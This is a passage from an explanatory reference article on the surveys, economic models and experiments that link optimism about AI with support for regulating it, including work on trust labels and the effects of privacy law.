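At least three-quarters of the optimistic executives and investors in this survey must want more oversight of AI than social media had. Samples of about 100 people have wide margins of error, but the minimum would still be 64% if both figures for executives were at the low end of their margins. Pew's totals are much less informative, because either most of the hopeful experts or only a fifth of them could want more regulation.

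Just Capital called the agreement between executives and investors "somewhat counterintuitive", since these groups have the most direct economic interest in AI. It suggested that they may prefer clear rules and a level playing field to the ambiguity of early attempts to regulate social media. The question may also explain part of the result, because social media grew with relatively little regulation, and an executive who is content with today's AI rules could still say that AI should have more than social media.

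The executives were less enthusiastic about measures that would cost their companies money. Two-thirds thought companies should spend no more than 5% of their AI investment, excluding infrastructure, on safety, while 59% of the public wanted them to spend more. Only 53% of executives thought companies should pay local taxes without special breaks, compared with 78% of the public. Perhaps it is easier to support oversight in general than to accept a specific cost.

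Optimistic executives also worry about AI. Among them, 52% were highly concerned about accidents and misuse, compared with 47% of the public, and 72% thought that wider use of AI by companies would make unemployment worse.

Other business surveys asked more detailed questions about rules but measured optimism less directly. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Center for Global Business Survey of U.S. Business Executives Assesses AI Impact* (2024) covers 885 executives and middle managers at for-profit companies in eight main sectors. About three-quarters supported laws requiring companies to be transparent about their use of AI and the data they collect, and a similar share supported outside audits of algorithms for bias. About 72% supported requirements to explain decisions that algorithms make on their own.

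The survey's closest measure of optimism is whether companies use AI. Companies in information technology, telecommunications, finance and manufacturing used it much more than those in retail, but opinions about regulation were similar across sectors. If executives in the sectors that use AI most also expect the most from it, their optimism doesn't seem to have made them noticeably less willing to accept rules.

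Digital Watch's *US businesses support AI regulation, survey finds* describes an older KPMG survey of 751 US business decision-makers, in which the heaviest users of AI were the most supportive of regulation. Among those whose companies had AI fully working at scale, 91% thought the government should be involved in regulating it, as did 75% of those who knew a lot about AI. The statement is so broad that agreeing with it is weak evidence of support for any particular law.

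The communications consultancy FGS Global (2026) interviewed 175 senior people from business, politics, academia and the media, including the chief executives of Siemens and Deutsche Bank, and polled about 20,000 citizens in North America, Europe and Japan. Interviewees expressed optimism that AI would raise productivity, while between 83% and 87% of the public, depending on the market, supported strict regulation. This contrast between hopeful leaders and a public that wants rules can't show whether hopeful leaders oppose regulation, because the optimism comes from the interviews and the support for rules from the polls. The firm also chose its interviewees, so their views may not be typical of leaders in general.

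### Technology founders are the main exception

Founders of technology companies have been much less supportive of regulation. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed more than 600 leaders and founders of American technology companies, along with campaign donors and members of the public. The founders favoured redistribution and held liberal views on social questions and globalisation but conservative views on regulation, a combination that was rare among other economic elites.

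Broockman and colleagues concluded that the founders' views came partly from predispositions, meaning their underlying political values, as well as from their business interests. If so, a founder might oppose a rule even when it would help their company. That makes it harder to explain technology optimists' support for regulation by self-interest.

The founders' views, however, are only indirect evidence about AI. Broockman and colleagues asked about government regulation of business more broadly, years before ChatGPT, when few people had an opinion on how governments should oversee AI. A founder who dislikes labour regulation might still want independent safety tests for the most capable AI models. The executives in Just Capital's survey also differed from the founders. Most ran or helped to run large organisations that use AI, and they might welcome rules that make the AI they buy safer,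 whereas a founder who sells AI would have to pay for the tests.

### Why elite groups differ

Knowing more about AI seems to raise hope much more than it lowers support for rules. Experts are over three times as likely as the public to expect AI to have a positive impact, but almost as likely as the public to worry that regulation will be too weak. Among the officials Hatz and colleagues studied, those with more education expected more innovation and better transport from AI. They were no more or less likely to support regulating it, but more likely to want stricter data privacy rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found that members of the public who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation.

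Professional interest more clearly affects whom people trust. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government. Industry experts may know more about the precautions their employers take, but their jobs also depend on the public believing in those precautions. Professional interest might also help explain why Lundgren and Tallberg's elite respondents cared less than others about putting safety before innovation, and why high earners in the Melbourne and KPMG study were less likely to think AI regulation necessary.

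Self-selection could bias most of these surveys towards support for rules. Pew's list of conferences covered policy, social science and ethics as well as engineering, and would have missed AI engineers who never publish. Just Capital promotes responsible business, and executives who answer its questions may be more sympathetic to oversight than those who don't. The samples may also contain too many optimists, since people who find AI exciting are more likely to work on it or invest in it. Together, the two kinds of selection could produce a group of hopeful people who support regulation even if the two attitudes were unrelated in the wider population. CivicPulse's samples of local officials avoid much of this problem, because CivicPulse chose officials at random and most had no professional connection to AI. In those samples, hope and support for regulation were almost unrelated.

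Elites often have little trust in the institutions that would regulate AI. In Pew's survey, 53% of experts had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in companies. Foreign policy experts were even more pessimistic. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* describes a survey in which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked experts to forecast the state of AI in 2035. Only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI. Three-quarters expected companies and other non-state actors to gain power over governments, and many worried about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

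These are forecasts, so they don't show how many of the 350 experts want stricter rules. People who expect little of governments could give up on regulation or want much stronger laws. In the University of Maryland's survey, executives with high trust in the government were more likely to support restrictions on exporting AI technology, which is some evidence that trust matters. But export restrictions are mainly meant to hold back a foreign rival, so an executive could support them and still oppose safety rules at home.

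## When does expecting more benefit make rules worth more?

People who expect the largest benefits from a technology have the most to gain from rules that help more people receive those benefits, and the most to lose from rules that delay them. Optimism can therefore lead someone to support or oppose a rule, depending on which effect they expect it to have.

A simple model, which is this reference's own device, separates these cases. Suppose a person expects a technology to bring a possible benefit B and a possible harm H, measured in the same units. Rules change the realised share, the fraction of the possible benefit that people actually receive, by Δr. They also cut the share of the harm that occurs by Δh, and they cost c. The person's gain from rules is then:

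Δr·B + Δh·H − c

Suppose H = 30, Δh = 0.3 and c = 5. Preventing harm is then worth 9, or 4 after subtracting the cost. If rules also raise the realised share of the benefit by ten percentage points (Δr = +0.1), they are worth 14 to an optimist who expects a benefit of 100 and 6 to someone who expects 20. If rules instead lower that share by five points (Δr = −0.05), they are worth −1 to the optimist and 3 to the other person, and their value is negative for anyone who expects a benefit B above 80.

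For a fixed H, greater optimism therefore makes rules more valuable only if Δr is positive. But optimists can still gain from rules when Δr is negative. Someone who expects a benefit of 60, for example, gains 1. If most optimists expected a benefit below 80, most would want rules, though they would have weaker reasons than pessimists. This resembles the American pattern, in which many optimists want more regulation but pessimists want it more often.

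Few people do such calculations before they answer a pollster, but the model shows which beliefs would give an optimist a reason to want rules.

### How the three explanations fit the model

The trust explanation gives a direct reason for a positive Δr. If 60% of the patients who could benefit from an AI diagnostic tool use it, and trusted rules raise that to 70%, Δr is +0.1. Under the licence-to-operate explanation, rules protect the benefits by making a scandal less likely, since a scandal might lead the public to reject the technology or a government to ban it.

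An enabling rule permits, under conditions, something the law previously forbade or left uncertain. Such a rule can have an even larger effect, because people may receive almost none of the benefit without it.

The explanation based on rivals' costs replaces the citizen's B with a company's private gain. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its value, a figure that the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) cites in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* as evidence that innovation mostly benefits everyone else. Suppose one company captures 2% of a technology worth 100. A new rule drives out rivals and raises the company's share to 3%, but also cuts the total benefit by 5%, to 95. The company then gets 2.85 instead of 2, and everyone else gets about 92 instead of 98. If the technology were worth 20, the same rule would add 0.17 to the company's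 gain instead of 0.85. So a more optimistic company would want the rule more, even though a citizen who shared its optimism would have more reason to oppose it.

### The optimist's case against rules

Andreessen argues that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He counts the Precautionary Principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology until there is good evidence that it is safe, among the enemies of progress. He blames it for stopping the spread of civilian nuclear power, which he considers perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. He also uses the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the people closest to the buyer have information that a central authority lacks. If safety regulators also lack this information, their rules prevent little harm. B is then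 huge, Δr is negative and Δh is near zero, so the optimist should oppose rules.

The argument has force because the people harmed by delay are hard to identify. A patient harmed by a faulty AI system can complain or sue, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a treatment had arrived a year earlier. Critics of slow drug approval make the same point.

How much an optimist loses from a delay depends on whether they expect the technology to improve and whether rules hold up that improvement. Suppose two people expect a benefit worth 1 in its first year, and both discount future benefits by 5% a year. One expects the benefit to stay the same for ever, which makes it worth 20 in total. The other expects it to grow by 4% a year, which makes it worth 100. If rules postpone use for a year while the technology keeps improving, both people lose about 1, the benefit of the year they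 miss. With the earlier values for harm and cost, rules are then worth about 3 to each of them, although one expects five times as much benefit as the other. But if rules also hold up the improvement, so that everything arrives a year late, the more optimistic person loses about 5 and rules are worth about −1 to them. Tests on finished products are more likely to postpone use, while limits on research are more likely to postpone improvement. Andreessen would probably reject this distinction, since he thinks people discover and improve things through markets.

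Fortune (2023) objected that AI could end lives as well as save them, and asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. A harder reply for an optimist to answer is that careless release can forfeit the benefits. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of a disaster that makes society abandon it. Rules cut that chance to 5%, but the delay they cause loses 5% of the benefit. Without rules, the expected share of the benefit realised is 80%. With them it is 95% of 95%, or about 90%, so Δr is +0.1. To break even on benefits alone, the rules would have to lower the chance of abandonment to about 16%.

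Nuclear power is hard to use as evidence either for or against strict rules. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that public preferences about regulating it have been highly sensitive to major events and perceived risks. If accidents did more than precaution to halt reactor building, stricter safety might have preserved more of the benefit. But the industry has had both strict rules and serious accidents, so it is hard to tell from its history which held it back more.

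Philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more formal case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his models, people alive today should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe, because they would otherwise lose the chance of much longer and better lives. Yet in many of the cases he models, the best strategy is to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. So even here a delay can be worthwhile if it comes when safety work can achieve the most.

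In the posted version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that he left out the perspective of someone who wants above all to minimise the risk of human extinction. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's calculation is about existing people, including Haggstrom, but Haggstrom disagrees because he is 58 and fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65.

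### When a more powerful technology is also more dangerous

So far H has not varied with B. If expected harm changes with expected benefit, the relationship between optimism and support for rules can reverse. The table keeps Δh at 0.3 and c at 5.

| Δr | H expected by a person with B = 20 | H expected by a person with B = 100 | Value of rules at B = 20 | Value of rules at B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
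| +0.1 | 30 | 30 | 6 | 14 |
| −0.05 | 30 | 30 | 3 | −1 |
| −0.05 | 30 | 50 | 3 | 5 |
| +0.1 | 60 | 20 | 15 | 11 |

In the third row, rules reduce the benefits, but the optimist still values the rules more because they expect a more powerful technology to do more harm. With these numbers, that happens whenever each extra unit of benefit brings more than a sixth of a unit of harm.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which a technology's benefits and potential harms grow together. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and sectors that have already switched may be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable tool does more harm when people misuse it.

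A sector should switch to the new technology when the gain from a year's use exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster trapping the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose. Suppose the year's gain is 1, the chance is 1%, and the lost output of the old technology is worth 33. After a disaster, the sector also suffers net damage that starts at 1 a year and grows as fast as the technology improves. At 3% growth and a 5% discount rate, this damage adds up to 50. The total loss is then 83, so the expected loss is 0.83 and the sector should switch now. At 4% growth, the damage adds up to 100, the expected loss is 1.33, and the sector should wait.

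These numbers are invented, but Acemoglu and Lensman prove the general result. When potential damages are large, faster growth calls for slower adoption after an initial period. Before that, faster growth can favour adoption, because it also widens the new technology's lead over the old one. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so adoption should start slowly and accelerate. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too early. Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this, and that temporary bans in the most dangerous sectors can help where governments can't set such taxes.

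Their result depends on the link between damage and quality. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) analyses a different harm, the cost of displacement that comes faster than an economy can absorb it. That cost depends on the speed of adoption, not on how much the technology adds to output. Some slower speed is better than instant adoption if the technology's gain is below a threshold, but no slower speed is better if the gain is above it. Greater optimism therefore weakens the case for slowing down here, as in the second row of the table.

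In both models, regulation is mainly a choice of speed, and a speed limit need not sacrifice much of the eventual benefit. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a technology whose developer learns about its effects both by scaling it up, which risks irreversible harm, and by waiting, which delays the gains. They show that an adaptive cap on how fast the technology can grow gives the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the developer learns or prefers.

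### When liking a technology makes it seem safe

Ordinary people may not expect more powerful technologies to be more dangerous. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that people who judged an activity or technology to be high in risk tended to judge it low in benefit, and that both judgements were related to how favourably they viewed it overall. If people like something, they tend to think it is both useful and safe.

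Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argue in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that risk and benefit should go together among the activities a society allows. Useful activities may be safe or dangerous, but society tends to ban those that are dangerous and useless. The researchers suggest that people see the reverse, with more benefit going with less risk, because they consult their general feeling about a thing instead of weighing its advantages and drawbacks separately. They call this shortcut the affect heuristic.

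In one experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half had roughly five seconds for each rating, and the rest could take as long as they liked. For each item, the correlation across students between perceived risk and perceived benefit averaged −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the other. The groups were small, but people who answer a long list of poll questions quickly may also show a stronger link between expecting benefits and seeing little risk than they would after some thought.

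In another experiment, more than 200 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading short texts about one or the other. A text describing nuclear power as low in risk reduced its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it didn't mention benefits. Across all the texts, when a student's rating changed as intended, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

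The low-risk text attributed the industry's safety partly to federal monitoring and regulation. Rules could therefore raise optimism, in addition to any effect optimism has on support for rules. But the text also praised the industry's safety record and plant design, so Finucane and colleagues' experiment can't show how much of the change came from regulation.

### Which link holds for AI

Among the general public, the evidence mostly favours the affect heuristic. In Cremaschi and colleagues' model of the German survey, 23% of people who strongly agreed that AI would make everyday life easier strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 64% of those who strongly disagreed. The optimists were also less likely to consider the EU's planned rules too lenient (26% against 39%). Fear of losing control accounted for most of the variation in opinions of how strict those rules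 were. Optimism had a much smaller influence, largely through that fear.

About 90% of the Germans wanted legal requirements of some kind, and the belief that AI would make life easier explained almost none of the variation in that answer. When nearly everyone already wants basic rules, even a strong link between hope and safety may not change support for them.

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports a US survey that asked separately about AI's impact on jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life. The answers had an alpha, a measure of consistency across questions, of 0.92, which implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between any two questions. Such similar answers about topics as different as jobs and healthcare suggest that people were answering partly from a general impression of AI. However, all five questions used the same scale, which may have made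 the answers look more alike.

A general feeling about a technology doesn't fully explain how people judge its benefits and risks. If it did, the same characteristics should mostly predict both judgements, in opposite directions. But in a survey on health chatbots, *LLMs for health* (2026), people who trusted institutions more saw greater benefits, as did people who had already used chatbots, while better-educated and left-leaning people saw greater risks. Opinions also depend on what the technology is used for. According to *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), earlier research by Brauner and colleagues found that people see AI that decides legal cases as high in risk and limited in benefit.

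Lundgren and Tallberg's figures may show a different pattern. The researchers asked people to place AI on a seven-point scale from opportunity to risk, and to rate on another seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. After adjusting for country, age, education and other characteristics, people on the risk side agreed by 0.63 points more than those on the opportunity side. People at the exact midpoint agreed least, by 0.21 points less than those on the opportunity side. Perhaps people who expect little from AI, good or bad, see little to regulate. Careless answering could also explain the lower agreement at the midpoint, because someone who clicks the middle of every scale will appear both neutral about AI and lukewarm about rules. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check.

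The link between power and danger seems stronger among AI researchers. Many of them expect good outcomes from superhuman AI and also fear an extremely bad one.

The negative slope in American polls therefore doesn't show that rules reduce the benefits of AI, or that optimists believe they do. In the last row of the table, rules raise the realised share, yet the optimist values them less than the pessimist does, because the optimist expects a third as much harm. To learn how optimists think rules affect the benefits, pollsters would have to ask them directly and compare people with similar fears.

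### Causes that affect both attitudes

Optimism and support for rules can also go together when neither affects the other. Suppose half of a population knows a lot about AI. Of these people, 60% are optimists and 80% want rules. Among the other half, 20% are optimists and 50% want rules. Within each half, optimists and everyone else are equally likely to want rules. Yet in the whole population, 72.5% of optimists want rules, compared with 60% of everyone else, because optimists are more likely to be well informed.

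Knowledge and education may raise both optimism about a technology and support for regulating it. On Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-point scale of support for regulation, people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly scored 0.26 points higher than others, and highly educated people scored 0.66 points higher than the least educated, other things being equal. Graduates are more optimistic in some American polls. But the health chatbot survey suggests that education raises perceived risk, so it may also increase support for rules by making people more fearful.

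As an explanation for why optimism and support for regulation rise together, trust in government is weaker than it first appears. Someone who trusts institutions might expect both a technology and its regulation to turn out well, and in the health survey, people with more trust did perceive greater benefits. But among Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents, people who trusted government more had a stronger preference for governments over technology companies as rule-makers, but did not show more support for regulation.

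People may also apply a general attitude about restricting AI to any proposal. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.64 between support for softer regulation and support for stronger measures such as bans. An optimist who weighed the consequences would treat the two very differently, since a ban gives up the benefits that softer rules might protect. Many people seem to judge both largely by the same general view of AI or of government. Party loyalty can have a similar effect, though in the United States it makes optimism and support for rules less likely to occur together.

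## Does regulation make people trust and use AI?

The trust explanation assumes that rules make people trust AI and use it more. Many survey respondents say rules would have this effect on them, but experiments support the idea only partly. In one of the most informative experiments, better information led people to choose better AI systems but often not to use AI more.

### How hidden quality shrinks a market

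The economic version of the argument comes from George Akerlof, who in 1970 described what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. He called the result a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a defective car.

Suppose companies sell AI tools that sort job applications. Half of the tools are good, worth 100 to an employer, and cost 70 to supply. The other half are bad, worth 20, and cost 10. Employers can't tell them apart, so they will pay no more than the average value, 60. Companies with good tools would lose money at that price, so they leave the market. Once employers realise that only bad tools remain, they will pay at most 20. The gain of 30 that each good tool would have created is lost, although employers still want good tools and companies can still make them.

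A credible outside check can bring good tools back to the market. If a testing body charges 5 per tool and certifies only the good ones, employers will pay up to 100 for a certified tool that costs 75 to supply, including the fee, so buyer and seller share a gain of 25. This gives makers of good tools a reason to want the check. Makers of bad tools have no such reason, because for a while they could charge 60 for a tool worth 20 to buyers who couldn't tell it was bad.

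The effect of certification on use depends on how many tools were already good. If 80% were good, the average value would be 84, and good tools would sell without certification, though for less than they were worth. Certification would raise their price but not their sales. In this example, it increases sales of good tools only if fewer than 62.5% of all tools are good. So an optimist who thinks most AI products are already good has little reason to want rules as a way to increase use, while one who thinks bad products are crowding out good ones has a strong reason.

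Companies could also disclose the quality of their products voluntarily. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, summarise the standard economic argument that nearly all of them would if buyers could verify the claims and disclosure cost nothing. In practice, companies disclose selectively, delay bad news or bury it in complicated documents. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, add that a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a list of them, while a rival that stays quiet avoids this. In a 2026 survey they cite of 56 venture capital practitioners, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to be more successful, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The paper is advocacy, published by the Digital Trust Council to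 argue for independent certification, but the survey shows that even professional investors have trouble judging quality.

Outside AI, disclosure has often worked roughly as Akerlof's theory predicts. In the research that Erlei and colleagues review, prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and sent more customers to the cleaner ones. Public report cards on healthcare providers also affected patients' choices, but led some providers to select patients by risk. Restaurants are much easier to inspect than AI systems, whose faults users may be unable to see even after use.

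### What must hold for a rule to raise trust

A rule increases demand directly only if people know it exists, believe someone enforces it, and care enough about what it covers to change what they do. Each condition shrinks the effect. If 17% of people know of a rule, half of them believe it is enforced, and the rule makes that half 20 percentage points more likely to use AI, total use rises by only 1.7 points.

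The 17% is realistic. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's study of 47 countries, 83% of respondents knew of no AI law. According to Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), only 9% of Australians had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute or National AI Plan, though after reading some basic information, most thought these could be effective. Cremaschi and colleagues cite early evidence that awareness of the EU's AI Act is uneven. Many people, including most of the Americans Pew surveyed, also doubt that their government can regulate AI effectively.

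Rules can also raise trust even when most people don't know about them. Few airline passengers could name a rule on aircraft maintenance, but most are willing to fly because aircraft rarely crash. A rule that removed dangerous AI products from the market could likewise raise trust through people's experience of the products that remained. This would take years, and survey experiments can't detect it because their participants only read about a rule. The history of medicines offers a longer test.

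The content of the rule also matters. Tamò‐Larrieux, Guitton and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating for trust*, examined 16 factors that affect trust in AI and other automation, and asked how far the law could change each one. They concluded that regulation is more likely to influence trust when it governs which tasks AI may perform than when it tries to make users aware of their tendency to rely too much on machines.

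### What people say they would do

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents, conducted with the Alan Turing Institute. Seventy-two percent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the 2022–23 survey. Somewhat fewer said the same of procedures for appealing against AI decisions (65%) and more information about how AI had contributed to a decision (61%). Concern grew about all six uses of AI covered in both surveys, while people's views of the overall benefits stayed about the same. The rise from 62% to 72% therefore probably reflects growing concern more than growing optimism.

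Feeling more comfortable with AI is also different from using it. Many Britons evidently started using AI without waiting for a law. By the time of the survey, 40% had used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, while the Ada Lovelace Institute was criticising the government for failing to legislate.

In an Australian survey of more than 2,300 people by the Tech Policy Design Institute, a Canberra think tank, 70% said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place (reported in Lagonsin, 2026, *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide*). Nearly half were open to using AI but waiting for safeguards, and another 40% already used it but would feel more comfortable if governance improved. Only 1% trusted AI completely, and 44% had little or no trust that people would use it responsibly.

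These figures are weak evidence of what people would do. Respondents can say yes without having to act on it, and each can imagine whichever "strong rules" they would like best. Some people also agree with almost any reasonable statement. People who say they are waiting for safeguards may be waiting for a useful product, a lower price or a friend's recommendation, none of which a new law would provide.

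The figures are better evidence of what people believe about regulation than of its effects. An optimist who thinks rules would make AI more widely used has a reason to want them, even if that belief is wrong. Seventy percent of Australians think rules would increase their own use of AI, so the idea is at least common. However, the published results don't give separate figures for the people who expect the most from AI, who may already use it and need less reassurance than others.

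### Trust and the perceived adequacy of rules

The Melbourne and KPMG researchers found that people who thought the existing rules and safeguards for AI were adequate tended to trust AI much more. The correlation was 0.67, so people's opinions of the rules could statistically account for about 45% of the variation in their trust. In the researchers' model of several influences on trust, institutional factors, including the adequacy of rules, had a standardized coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for perceived benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks. This means that if two people differ by one standard deviation in their confidence in institutions but are alike in the other respects, the model predicts that their trust in AI will differ by 0.62 standard deviations.

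Taken literally, the results mean that confidence in institutions matters nearly three times as much as expected benefits. But the researchers asked about rules and trust in the same survey, so the statistics can't show which affects the other. People who trust AI may assume that the rules are adequate. Because 83% knew of no AI law, most people who judged the rules were probably judging something they had never heard of, which makes this more likely. A general liking for AI, of the kind Finucane and colleagues studied, would also lead people to answer both questions favourably.

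Comparing countries doesn't show whether regulation makes people trust AI either. The European Union has one of the world's strictest AI laws, but people in most European countries trusted AI less than Indians did. This could mean that strict rules don't create trust, or equally that governments adopt them where people are already wary.

Support for regulation also varies with whom people trust. Bullock and colleagues, in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023 that asked separately about trust in the government, in AI companies and in the technology. People who trusted the government more were more supportive of both softer measures, such as slowing AI development, and stronger ones, such as bans. People who trusted AI companies or AI itself were less inclined to support restrictions.

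The trust explanation can account for this. It applies best to people who want AI's benefits but don't trust the companies, because they have a lot to gain from rules. It applies poorly to optimists who already trust the companies, since they may see little need for rules. It also implies that if rules raised trust, demand for further rules would fall. However, Bullock and colleagues' results would look much the same if people supported restrictions on companies they disliked, without any thought of using AI more.

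Lundgren and Tallberg found a different pattern in their seven countries. People with high trust in technology firms agreed slightly more strongly that AI requires regulation than people with low trust did. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, on the edge of statistical significance. Differences in question wording may explain the contrast with the American survey, since someone who trusts AI companies can agree that AI needs some regulation and still oppose a ban or a forced slowdown.

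### Labels that certify AI as trustworthy

Experiments avoid the problem of which came first because researchers randomly choose who learns about a safeguard. Many test labels, the simplest form of Akerlof's outside check. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) noted in *Bridging the Communication Gap* that studies of these labels had conflicting results.

Some of the largest positive effects come from three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system, MyJob, to decide whom to interview. Some saw a certification label. In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised their intention to use such systems by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a simple label raised it by 2.2 points, and one listing seven principles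 of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5.

These effects are very large, but most participants were young, well-educated people living in Germany, recruited through social media and direct messages. The third experiment used 846 people on the survey platform Prolific, chosen to resemble the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers also told everyone in it that certification labels existed. The effect shrank to about half a point, still clearly larger than zero. It was about the same for the high-stakes system, MyJob, as for the low-stakes one, a music recommender.

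Participants trusted an unlabelled system less after seeing a labelled one. This is expected in a market for lemons, where certifying good products makes the others look worse. But it means a label can move people from one AI product to another, so total use may rise by less than the effect on the labelled product suggests.

In a study by the psychologist Pfeuffer, participants judged imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some of which had a traffic-light label rating how trustworthy their AI was. Higher ratings raised participants' trust, their intention to use the products and how much they thought the products were worth. Akerlof's argument depends on the last effect, because good producers gain from a check only if buyers will pay more for quality.

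*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which trust seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems. However, people who trusted the institution that issued the seal trusted the system more. Participants most wanted a seal showing that someone had formally verified the system, though they understood this kind least.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system will always behave in a specified way, for example that it will never recommend a risky investment to a cautious customer. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested whether such a proof would persuade ordinary investors. They asked 520 people to imagine handing some of an inheritance to an adviser. Three groups had an automated adviser. One was told nothing about its quality, another that a reliable agency had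 certified it, and the third that it had a mathematical proof. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

The kind of assurance had almost no effect on trust. The median investment was higher with the verified adviser, at €65,000 against €50,000, but Tausch and colleagues treat this difference only as a description of their sample. Trust changed substantially when they then told participants that the investment had succeeded or failed. People seem to learn more from what a system does than from what an expert says about it, which favours rules that improve products over rules that only label them.

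Tausch and colleagues and Fischer and colleagues both discuss the theory of a trust tipping point, according to which labels help when people's trust in a system is below some threshold but add little above it. This might explain part of the conflict, but de Almeida and colleagues found that a label worked about as well for a music recommender as for a hiring system, even though people are probably warier of the hiring system.

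A label's issuer is probably at least as important. In Fischer and colleagues' 16 interviews, mostly with people who work with AI, trust in a label depended mainly on its usability and its issuer's credibility. Interviewees disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves. Governments may also struggle to earn this credibility. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 experiment in Belgium in which researchers showed people general information about the ethics of government AI projects. The information had little effect on people's trust in the projects or support for them. Their existing trust in government and in AI, and their worries about privacy, predicted their answers better than the information did.

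### Does the law itself change willingness to use AI?

In *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the effect of law, which covers a whole market rather than a single product, as a label does. In April 2024, they described an imaginary AI app called Smart-Scan to 890 people in the United States and 844 in Europe. The app would help users write emails if it could read their correspondence. The researchers randomly varied whether the app stored the data in the EU, the United States or Hong Kong, and therefore which data protection law applied.

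People were 8 to 11 percentage points more willing to use the app if it stored their data in the EU rather than in Hong Kong. Neither more detailed information about the privacy risks nor switching the app on by default made a clear difference. Brandimarte and colleagues conclude that strong legal protection makes people less worried about sharing data with AI products.

The comparison with the United States is weaker evidence, because willingness was about four points higher for the EU, a small difference relative to the margins of error. Hong Kong differs from the EU in more than its privacy law, and some participants may have worried about Chinese state surveillance. Americans were more willing to use the app when the data stayed in their own country, which suggests that familiarity matters as well as legal protection. Even so, the study provides some of the better evidence for the trust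 explanation, because participants responded to where a law applies even though no label described the product as trustworthy.

The experiment tested the EU's data protection rules, not its AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024 and is phasing in. The Act's effect is difficult to measure because AI use was growing quickly for other reasons at the same time. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) covers two countries that share the Act, and its title describes trust as similar and use as uneven. If so, neither the law nor trust can explain much of the difference in use between them.

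### Why rules can discourage the companies that use AI

Rules that reassure a company's customers may also impose duties on the company. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) tested how managers respond to regulation in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* In August 2019 they surveyed 1,245 American managers in healthcare, retail and transport at businesses with at least 50 employees. Every manager read that early adopters of AI were beginning to benefit. A control group then read about the work still needed to use AI well, including dealing with bias, safety and privacy. Each of the other groups instead read about one of four kinds of regulation.

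One group of managers read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress that would have required companies to disclose their AI systems and report on their safety, bias and privacy. They planned to use AI in 0.55 fewer business processes than the control group, or about 16% of the average of 3.4 across all managers. Reading about a regulator for the manager's own industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for healthcare, produced a smaller reduction that was not statistically significant.

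Lee and colleagues' industry texts described rules of very different strictness, so the study is weak evidence that industry rules are better for adoption than general ones. The transport text emphasised the regulator's wish to remove unnecessary barriers and issue voluntary guidance, and hardly described a new burden. The Australians in the Tech Policy Design Institute's survey also preferred industry rules, with 49% wanting them, alone or alongside a general AI law.

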